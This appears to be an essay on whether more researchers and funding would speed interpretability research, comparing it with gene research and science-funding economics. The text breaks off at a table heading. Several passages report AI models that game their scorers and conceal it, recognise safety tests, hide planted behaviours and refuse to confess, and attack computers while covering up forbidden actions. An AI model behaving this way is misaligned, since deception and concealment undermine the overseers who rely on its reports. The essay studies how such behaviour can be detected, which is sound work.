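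Two biologists predicted in 2007 that the list of baker's yeast gene functions would be nearly complete by about 2020. Tantoso and colleagues now expect it to take about another 50 years. They searched about 100,000 papers for the names of yeast genes and recorded when each gene first appeared. In the late 1990s, about 300 genes a year appeared for the first time. A quarter of a century later, about 30 a year did, even though the number of papers on yeast genes had kept rising.

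Some of this decline was inevitable. Only 640 genes had never appeared in the papers by 2023, so a rate of 300 a year would have used them up in about two years. But other genes still needed more work. Tantoso and colleagues divided each paper's credit among the genes it named and found that 2,087 genes, including the 640, had received less than one paper's worth of credit. The number of genes reaching one paper's worth each year had fallen to about its level in the late 1980s.

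They report one sign that new technology helped. Genes first named after 2000 took about 14 years to build up ten papers' worth of literature, compared with about 20 years for all genes first named since 1965. But this comparison makes recent research look faster than it was, because the average includes only genes that have already reached that threshold. A gene first named in 2005 that will need 30 years to reach it is not counted yet.

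Paper counts can also understate progress. Carme and colleagues found that smaller fission yeast studies now cover three times as many genes per paper, on average, as in 2000, while the number of these papers published each year has fallen slightly over the past decade. The results then have to be added to the database, which has two curators and one developer. By December 2025 it had processed about 68% of the suitable papers, and the scientists who wrote the papers had done much of the recent work. Hiring more experimenters without more curators would therefore partly just add to the backlog of unprocessed papers.

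### Why extra research goes to the same genes

Much of the additional research on yeast went to genes that biologists already knew well. Tantoso and colleagues found that about 45% of the literature covered just 235 genes, less than 4% of the total, while about 12% covered another 4,120 genes, well over half of the total.

Researchers study human genes just as unevenly. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that the 16% of human genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The share of genes that had been the sole subject of a study was rising at a constant rate. The team estimated that at that rate, biologists would need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

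To find out why, Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 properties of each gene and trained a statistical model to predict how many papers it had. Fifteen of the properties accounted for most of the model's accuracy. They included the amount of the gene's product in cells, the gene's length and its sensitivity to mutations, all of which affect how easily biologists could study the gene with older methods. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. Adding the number of papers on the gene's relatives in other species raised the correlation to 0.87.

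A similar model predicted which genes received NIH money, with a correlation of 0.70. When Stoeger and colleagues added more than 3,000 facts about links between genes and diseases, the correlation rose only to 0.73. Medical importance had some influence, but past research and ease of study seem to have mattered more. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of biological importance, yet they received 13 times as much attention.

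Individual scientists may have good reasons to stay with familiar genes. They already have the chemicals and methods to study them, and Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who work on obscure genes may face greater career risk. Even NIH grants for exploratory or innovative research led to the same imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half the resulting papers.

Habit is only part of why some genes are neglected. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied human genes with a random sample from outside the top 10,000. The typical gene in the top 500 was nearly four times as active across the body's tissues. Neglected genes also tended to have evolved more recently and to be active in fewer tissues, so they may have no counterpart in a mouse or a fly, and experiments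 on them may need a specialised kind of human cell. Some of the most neglected genes may also matter less.

New methods that measure thousands of genes at once could have corrected the imbalance, but so far they haven't. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, 44% of the genes that an NIH programme identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's research had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

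This is the best evidence here that *λ* is below 1 in biology. A larger workforce should characterise new genes faster if newcomers spread out over unexplored genes, but not if most of them study familiar ones. Later papers on a familiar gene may still explain how its protein works in another tissue or disease, but each one probably adds less to the overall account of the genome than the first good paper on a neglected gene. Funders can change this by paying for systematic work on neglected genes, so *λ* depends partly on how they spend the money.

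### New tools and sudden jumps

Before the yeast genome project, four decades of classical genetics had put 769 genes and other markers on the yeast genetic map. Geneticists looked for mutants with visible defects and then located the responsible genes on the chromosomes. Sequencing revealed about 6,200 likely genes in seven or eight years. The average rate of discovery rose from about 19 a year to more than 800.

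Larger teams and budgets contributed to that rise, but more people using the old method probably could not have matched it. Classical geneticists could find a gene only if damaging it had an effect they could notice, a restriction that sequencing removed.

DNA sequencing then became much cheaper. Scannell writes that its efficiency improved faster than that of computer chips. For comparison, a technology that doubled in efficiency every two years would be about a thousand times cheaper after 20 years. A larger workforce alone could not have produced a gain of that size, even if progress had increased in exact proportion to the number of workers.

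Protein structures are another example. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades, biologists worked out these shapes by experiment, one protein at a time, and a difficult one could take a laboratory years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict many shapes accurately from the order of the molecules in the chain. Biologists could then get useful predictions for proteins that no laboratory had studied.

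Both tools sped up one step of the work much more than the whole. The yeast sequence revealed thousands of genes, but biologists still had to find out what most of them did. Drug development became less productive in the decades when sequencing and chemical screening became far cheaper, because the main obstacle was finding out whether a drug would help patients. Eliminating a step that takes up a tenth of the work speeds up the whole by only 11%, by the same formula as for easy access to data.

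Interpretability may already have had part of its speedup. Sparse autoencoders have produced long lists of features, much as sequencing produced long lists of genes. Yeast biologists had a complete list of genes in 1996, but 27 years later they still didn't know what one in seven of them did.

### Effort, method, or effort that led to the method?

New tools take effort to produce. AlphaFold learned from an archive of structures that experimenters had built up over decades. Scannell quotes a description of the protein-folding problem as a "seventy-year symbiotic relationship between molecular biology and computer science". Many of the structures in that archive would have seemed to add little when laboratories published them, and a funder who judged structural biology by its annual output might have cut its funding.

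More people can therefore make a jump happen sooner. Suppose each researcher in a field has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of inventing a transformative tool. A field of 200 people would take ten years on average to invent one, and a field of 2,000 would take one year. On these assumptions, returns are proportional to the number of researchers, even if everything else the newcomers do duplicates existing work.

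These assumptions are optimistic. Researchers who all try the same approach don't have independent chances of success, and some tools need other advances first. Ten times as many biologists in 1975 could not have built AlphaFold, because they had neither the computers nor enough known protein structures. Researchers may also lack the incentive to build tools. Scannell points out that once a better laboratory model of a disease reveals a promising treatment, competitors can use the discovery without paying for the model. Companies therefore spend too little on such models and too much on new compounds. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that almost everyone involved considered inadequate.

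The evidence from biology suggests that extra research produces more progress, but usually less than proportionally. The study of NIH grants is the strongest evidence that extra research helps. The shortfall is clearest in the concentration of work on familiar genes, because trends in drugs and death rates reflect too many other influences. These findings don't give a value of *λ* that can be applied directly to interpretability, but values well below 1 seem realistic if newcomers are left to choose the most convenient problems. A funder could probably do better by reserving part of the money for neglected problems and for tools that everyone can use, which individual researchers and companies have less reason to pay for.

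## Has interpretability's output grown with its effort?

At the two growth rates used earlier, 21% and 109% a year, the number of interpretability researchers would have risen by a factor of 1.5 to 4.4 from 2023 to 2025. Output is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the features and circuits in a language model. Biologists have a nearly complete list of human genes, so they can work out what share of them they understand.

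### Scores that can rise without understanding

Since researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against the true ones, they often judge it by how well it can rebuild the network's activity from a few features. The usual score is

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activity).

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

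In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this score on artificial activity that they built from known features. They created 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and combined about 20 at a time. Four leading types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth found 43%.

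They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with handicapped versions, in which they kept one part at or near random values. The handicapped versions did about as well, scoring 0.87 against the normal versions' 0.90 for how easily their features could be described, 0.69 against 0.72 for matching known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

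One of the handicapped versions could still learn, which makes this result slightly less damning. Its features had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A feature at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it learned in training. Even so, scores that barely distinguish fully trained features from partly random ones are a poor measure of a field's progress.

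Google DeepMind's interpretability team had relied on such scores. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in the first six months the team learned little about whether they could make a model's activity readable. The team improved the reconstructions but did not know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

### Four yardsticks

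The table compares growth in four other measures of output with growth in the workforce over the same years. The last column uses both growth rates.

| Measure of output | Start | Latest | Rise in output | Rise in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at five AI conferences | 13 (2023) | 100 (2025) | 7.7-fold | 1.5 to 4.4-fold |
| Largest model studied, in parameters | 70 billion (2023) | about 1 trillion (2026) | 14-fold | 1.8 to 9.1-fold |
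| Share of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpreted | 1.7% (2023) | about 70% of a sample (2026) | 41-fold | 1.8 to 9.1-fold |
| Safety tasks where interpretability clearly beat simpler methods | none (2025) | a few at most (2026) | no percentage | 1.2 to 2.1-fold |

Khanbayov and Kurban's paper counts imply an elasticity of 1.4 if the workforce grew by 109% a year, and 5.4 if it grew by 21%. A likely reason for such high values is that the name "mechanistic interpretability" became fashionable, so people used it for work they would previously have called something else. It would be surprising if each researcher had become that much more productive in two years.

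The size of the largest model studied depends mainly on which models companies build and who has access to them. It also doesn't show how closely researchers looked. A DeepMind team spent months studying the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model. The trillion-parameter figure comes from Goodfire, whose researcher Nick Cammarata says people can now understand most neurons in models of that size. Understanding what a neuron responds to is a much smaller job than explaining how a model performs a task.

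Cammarata is also the source of the figures for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. In October 2026 he reported that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. He argues that researchers had misread many neurons. For example, one neuron in an image model fired for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, so it seemed to represent two unrelated concepts. He thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face.

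The sample of 500 is large enough, with a chance error of only about four percentage points either way, but the two figures use different standards. Deciding that a neuron has one main meaning, possibly a broad one such as "pointed objects", is easier than predicting when it will fire. Cammarata gives a preliminary figure of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda objects that neurons work in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with one for socks, and a list of single meanings would not show that.

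The comparison with simpler methods is the most demanding of the four, because to pass it interpretability must have achieved something that people could not have done as well without it. In August 2025 Potts illustrated the lack of such successes in AI safety with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had started flattering its users extremely heavily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes informally and fixed them with further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use a circuit at any stage.

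The best candidate since then is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had learned to recognise safety tests. Changing the model's internal activity had a real advantage because it is very difficult to write tests too realistic for a model to recognise. But a rise from zero to one can't be expressed as a percentage, so this measure can't provide an elasticity. It shows only that successes have been rare, whereas papers and model sizes grew faster than the workforce.

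### The case that returns have been poor

Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence in AI Frontiers is a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Typical images were too strange to match to a concept.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
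- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.
- The months-long Chinchilla study found neurons that seemed to perform a task, but they did less well after a slight change in its format, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

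The list is selective, and some of it is only loosely about mechanistic interpretability. Many saliency methods were meant to find which pixels mattered, without explaining how the model used them. The Chinchilla study was also a partial success, since it found neurons that contributed to the task. Still, it is troubling that both saliency maps and sparse autoencoders had many users before anyone showed that a partly random version gave similar results. This check doesn't have to take much computing, since each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on a single processor.

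Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the result about harmful requests in March 2025. They wanted to know whether autoencoders could help with a task that people cared about for its own sake, and chose detecting users' harmful intent, even when a user disguised a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, along with innocent requests that looked harmful.

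An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activity at one layer, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

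They had expected the opposite result, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They lowered the priority of autoencoder research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

Other researchers were also disappointed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues report that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. Earlier claims of success that relied on weak comparisons may therefore overstate the field's output.

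These tests suit probes better than autoencoders in one way. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of what they are looking for, whereas an autoencoder can find things nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues' autoencoders showed that the team's harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to detect formatting instead of harm. The team thought it might have found this without autoencoders, given more time. It later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that people who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

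These results are part of the background to Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. Wiblin summarises Nanda's change of mind about the field as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### The case that returns have been good

In 2024, Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the first time anyone had extracted millions from a commercial language model. Anthropic then moved on to circuits. Amodei describes some that show a model planning its rhymes before it writes a line of poetry, and others that use the same concepts in several languages. Testing a model's answers could not have established these facts about how it works. But when Amodei wrote in April 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

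Potts argues that interpretability has also helped people build better AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside image networks to design the best image classifier available at the time. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, later helped researchers improve a different type of language model. Hendrycks and Hiscott leave out these benefits when they call interpretability's returns "roughly nonexistent", although neither is a safety benefit.

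The most direct test of whether researchers can find a hidden problem in a model is an auditing exercise that Anthropic ran, which Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about the flaw then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of that data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

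This is encouraging, but only four teams took part, and the three that succeeded had the training data as well as the model's internals, so we can't tell how much of their success came from interpretability. The researchers had also planted a single flaw and told the teams there was something to find.

Anthropic has since used interpretability on models it was about to release. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic says it "experimented with" three methods as practical tools: sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another; and activation oracles, which are AI models trained to describe another model's activity in words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's researchers also used autoencoder features to study Claude Mythos Preview, including some they labelled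 "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These uses show that Anthropic found the methods worth trying, but not that the methods caught anything other tests would have missed.

#### Reading words a model has not written

More specific evidence comes from a newer paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. The lens estimates which words a model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity would affect the model's final layer, at the same position and later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying *J* by the layer's activity *h* on a new prompt gives a result that the model's own output step can turn into a ranked list of words.

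When researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests, its list sometimes included words the model had not written, such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the activity corresponding to these words could bring out malicious behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from a biased scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

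Gurnee and colleagues say the lens is approximate. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token (a word or part of one), and its output for roughly the first third of the model's layers is mostly unreadable. They also already knew what was wrong with the two specially trained models, which made a word such as "bias" easier to recognise as a clue. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, treats the result warily because so many earlier papers have claimed to read a model's mind. But the lens did not require a large new catalogue of features, and it suggests simple methods can still reveal something new.

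### Detecting most problems by 2027

In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he forecast that reliable diagnosis of advanced models was five to ten years away, so the goal was ambitious even by his own estimate.

Nobody can measure progress towards this goal directly on a real model, because nobody knows how many problems it has. The closest substitute is a set of models with known problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, made from an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at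 the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for instance by starting the target's answer and letting it continue. These tools, which were not interpretability tools, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest target models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and a method meant to steer the target model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

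These results depend on both the quality of the tool and the skill of the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a good guess. A more capable agent or a human expert might do better, as the teams in Anthropic's exercise did. But if interpretability could already detect most problems reliably, it should at least have beaten varied prompting on flaws researchers had planted.

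There is little sign that Anthropic has reached the goal since then. In December 2026, Lindsey's list of current research directions still included monitoring misaligned thoughts that a model does not put into words. He said this had become more urgent for two reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team has put a lot of work into finding out why these incidents happened. Explaining an incident afterwards is valuable, but the goal was to detect problems. When he wrote, Anthropic had a few weeks left if "by 2027" means the start of that year, or about a year if it means the end.

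### Why the record is mixed

Interpretability is a young field and may still be building tools that will become useful later. Cammarata's work fits this explanation, since he found far more when he returned with better tools to a model he had studied three years earlier. So does the Jacobian lens, which makes a model's middle layers easier to read than an older method, the logit lens, did. But the field's youth can't be the whole explanation. If it were, we would expect existing tools to gradually start outperforming other methods, yet sparse autoencoders still gave little benefit in AuditBench, more than two years after researchers began applying them to language models.

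Researchers may also have already found what was easy to find. Early researchers could pick out neurons with obvious meanings, such as car detectors. The obstacles Google DeepMind's team now lists are harder. Concepts can be spread over several layers, and some models compensate when researchers disable a component, which hides what that component did. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If he is right, returns could fall sharply once researchers have explained the observable part.

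However, several of the most useful recent results came from very simple methods. The best way to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested used the difference in its activity between a single pair of prompts. Linear probes, which have been around for years, did remarkably well at detecting harmful intent. This suggests that the field hasn't run out of easy discoveries. Another explanation for slower progress is that developers keep replacing models with larger ones, so researchers may be getting better at a task that is also getting harder.

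The evidence that effort went to the wrong method is stronger. Researchers put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, partly because they hoped these would find cleaner concepts than simpler methods could. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes on harmful requests and no better than the single pair of prompts on test awareness. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest why the field took so long to notice: the usual scores looked good whether or not the autoencoders worked. Cammarata's claim, if it holds up, would mean that researchers also misread some of the evidence that had persuaded them they needed autoencoders.

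Autoencoders were worth testing when researchers thought they might make every model readable. The mistake was probably to put so many people on one approach before comparing it with simple alternatives, though this was less obvious at the time. Like biologists' concentration on familiar genes, this is a form of duplication, and it lowers *λ*. Ten times as many researchers in 2024 might mostly have produced more autoencoders. The same history gives more reason to hope that additional researchers would help now, provided they don't all choose the same method again.

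#### What data would settle it

A yearly test could help distinguish the three explanations. Teams of equal size would have two weeks to find the same kinds of planted flaws, with only some teams using interpretability tools. If the field is merely young, the advantage from interpretability should grow steadily as its tools mature. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the advantage should stop growing whatever method people try, and each further success should take more hours. If the method was wrong, teams that stay with autoencoders should make little progress, while teams that switch methods should improve quickly.

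Nobody has published such a series. AuditBench is a good start because its models, agent and scoring system are public, so others can repeat the test. But its results come from a single period and don't include the number of researcher-years that went into each tool. Future versions would also have to run old tools with new AI agents, or improvements in the agents would look like progress in interpretability. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms, which would make results from different groups easier to compare.

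Data on effort are just as scarce. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on the pragmatic approach that Nanda's team recommends, but there is no matching annual series for sparse autoencoders. Someone could build a rough one from Wang and colleagues' collection of 13,000 studies, which records each study's methods. Counting each method's authors by year would show how concentrated the field became and how fast researchers left autoencoders after the negative results of 2025.

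## What limits how fast interpretability can absorb people and money?

Extra researchers could help interpretability, especially if they work on different methods, but the field may not be able to absorb them as fast as funders could pay for them. There is little research on how to expand a small field quickly, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* notes that the best ways to grow a new field "remain unclear". Some of the obstacles are well documented in other sciences, though, and a few of them seem weaker in interpretability.

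### Too few people to supervise newcomers

An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety the year before, so the fellowships will produce three or four newcomers for every established researcher. Applicants are also plentiful, as many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of them.

Experienced people are scarce. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they prefer candidates whom they or trusted colleagues have already worked with. Some interviewees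 wanted to assess candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows, because that is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

These impressions come from interviews about all of AI safety, including policy work, and MATS Research has an interest in the subject because it trains people for these jobs. But Nanda describes the same limit within interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published Wiblin's interview, that "you can only grow teams so fast, you can only spread mentorship so thin".

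A simple calculation shows how much this could slow the field. Suppose each senior researcher supervises two juniors at a time, juniors need three years before they can supervise others, and half of them stay in the field. The number of seniors then doubles every three years, and a tenfold increase takes ten years. If each senior supervised four juniors, it would take about six years, but paying for more juniors than the seniors can supervise would not shorten either time.

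These numbers are invented, and interpretability has so far grown much faster than they imply, roughly doubling each year on the faster of the earlier estimates. One likely reason is that people in a field this young can start supervising after a year or two. When Nanda spoke to 80,000 Hours at 26, he had worked in the field for about four years and had already supervised around 50 people. He says weekly meetings are often enough to get a newcomer to a paper at a top conference in three or four months. He also advises newcomers to look for mentors among people who have only recently written a good paper themselves.

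Newcomers quickly learn to run experiments, but MATS Research found that the most elusive skill was research taste, the ability to choose promising projects and drop bad ones without constant guidance. Most organisations currently want people who can carry out an existing plan, although MATS Research thinks training people who can set new plans may be worth more. A funder could help by paying experienced scientists from other fields to move into interpretability, or by paying for research managers, who can keep projects on track without being outstanding researchers.

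### Money that turns into higher pay

When funding grows but the number of scientists doesn't, some of the money raises their pay without adding to the research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that US government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in occupations related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to the column *rerouting the pork barrel*, wages did not rise in this way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work.

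Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. A programme that officials expected to produce 100 extra researcher-years might produce only 67 to 77. Employers who received no government money also had to pay more for the same people, so they could afford less research.

How much money is lost in this way depends on how readily people enter the field when pay rises. Let *ε* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in researchers when pay rises by one per cent. If the whole budget goes on pay,

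number of researchers is proportional to budget^(*ε*/(1+*ε*)).

If *ε* is 0.5, ten times the budget funds 2.2 times as many researchers, each paid 4.6 times as much. It funds 3.2 times as many if *ε* is 1, and 6.3 times as many if *ε* is 4.

The supply of junior interpretability researchers should be fairly elastic, because spending on the whole field is too small to affect what machine-learning graduates earn in general. For the few people who can lead a team, the elasticity *ε* may be close to zero for several years, and a new employer can hire them only by outbidding another employer. Salaries also depend on what AI companies will pay for other kinds of work. In July 2025 Wiblin mentioned reports of a $100 million signing bonus for someone joining Meta's AI project. That would pay for 200 interpretability researchers for a year at $500,000 each.

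Investors seem keen to fund interpretability. Nanda said he was baffled that Goodfire could raise $50 million before it had a product. This suggests that at least some parts of the field have more trouble finding people than money.

### How long it takes to learn the field

Each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new. Benjamin Jones looked for this effect in American patents in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose equation contains *λ* and *φ*.) Among inventors who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch technologies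 between patents, a sign that they were specialising.

Jones had to look up inventors' birth dates on a public website. He found a unique match for about 56,000 of the 224,000 inventors he searched for, and those matched were not a random sample. But team size rose in all 36 technology categories he examined.

Jones found that inventors got their first patent at much the same average age in every field, including those with less to learn. In fields where patents built on more earlier patents, teams were larger and inventors more specialised. His explanation is that people choose between fields as well as within them, and few will train for years longer in one field if another pays as well, so where there is more to learn, they learn a narrower part of it. On this account, interpretability's youth helps mainly because one person can understand a larger share of the field, so small teams can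 do complete projects.

Someone with a technical education needs only a short period of extra training to switch to interpretability. Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability "a very shallow field", because a newcomer needs few concepts to follow the latest papers. For people who can already program and know some machine learning, he recommends at most a month of full-time work, around 200 hours, on the basics. He then suggests two to four weeks of projects lasting one to five days each, working up to projects of a week or two.

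Short training is a big advantage if results are needed soon. Four years of training takes up 40% of a ten-year period, while four months takes up about 3%. This advantage may also last longer than it did in other young fields. If many findings stop applying when companies replace their models, newcomers won't have to learn them.

The month is a minimum for starting research, but jobs require more. Nanda says one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers is weak engineering, such as being unable to work in a large codebase written by many people.

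### When a field becomes too crowded for new ideas

Scientists can read only a small fraction of what a large field publishes. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that published many papers a year, the most cited papers tended to stay the same. Authors struggled to get published, read and cited unless they referred to well-known work, and new papers rarely gained wide attention by gradually gaining readers.

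If a field's size causes this pattern, a much larger interpretability field could produce more papers while its researchers remained slow to notice the best ones. But Chu and Evans concede in the paper's supplement that a field's age, rather than its size, might explain the pattern. A new field may try many approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. Citations would then become concentrated as the field grew, even if growth did no harm.

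An immunologist with more than fifty years' experience writes in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* that information overload has changed how immunologists work, and that the number of papers in most disciplines has grown about 16-fold over their career. That is a doubling every 12 or 13 years. The number of interpretability papers has been rising much faster, although from a very low base.

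Interpretability researchers already have some trouble telling good work from bad. Nanda estimates that perhaps one in three papers people share on Twitter deserves attention. When Wiblin asked how to keep up with the field, Nanda had no good answer and thought someone should start a newsletter.

#### Were sparse autoencoders a case of crowding?

The rush into sparse autoencoders looks like what Chu and Evans describe, but the cause was probably different. The leading conferences published only 27 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2024, few enough for one person to read them all. Google DeepMind's team also quickly gave autoencoders a lower priority after they did badly in its own tests, which suggests that the field was not trapped by its most famous papers.

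A more likely cause is that a few people decide what a small field works on. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* writes that, before a technique has strong results, AI laboratories choose what to invest in for haphazard reasons, such as what appeals to research leaders and whether good people are free. If a handful of leaders find the same idea exciting, much of the field follows. Adding independent groups would reduce this crowding, whereas adding people under the same leaders would increase it. Some of the crowding also continued after the negative results, and in September 2025 Nanda still described autoencoders as an oversubscribed area.

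#### Small teams or large ones?

A funder who wants independent groups also has to decide how big they should be. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and concluded that small teams tend to introduce new ideas and large teams to develop existing ones. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, that funders should act like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

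Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, people stop citing that work and *D* is high.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that the result comes from a flaw in this index. Large teams cite more references, which makes a later paper more likely to cite at least one of them. Suppose each reference has a 2% chance of appearing in a later paper that cites the original. With 20 references, 33% of those later papers will cite at least one of them, and with 60 references, 70% will. If we ignore *c*, *D* falls from about 0.3 to −0.4, though the paper is no less original. When the analysis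 of about 60 million publications compared papers with similar numbers of references, large teams scored higher than small ones. A new measure that considers one reference at a time also favoured large teams, and it better identified recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize work.

Wu's group has replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) that the new measure misclassifies development as disruption and is itself sensitive to the length of the reference list. After allowing for that length, they still find that large teams are more likely to develop existing ideas. An earlier defence, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), reported that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to show up in citations.

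Both sides published their latest papers in October 2026, and it is too early to say who is right. This research is therefore a poor basis for choosing team sizes in interpretability. Even if Wu's group is right, a decade may be too long to wait. The history of autoencoders is a better reason to fund several independent approaches, whatever the size of each team. But every independent group needs a leader, so the shortage of senior people limits this remedy for crowding.

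### Who can get at the models

Biologists in many countries can order the same strain of yeast. Interpretability researchers can likewise download open models, but only a company's staff and outsiders it grants access can study the internals of its closed models. The table lists the minimum someone needs for different kinds of work.

| Work | Access needed |
|---|---|
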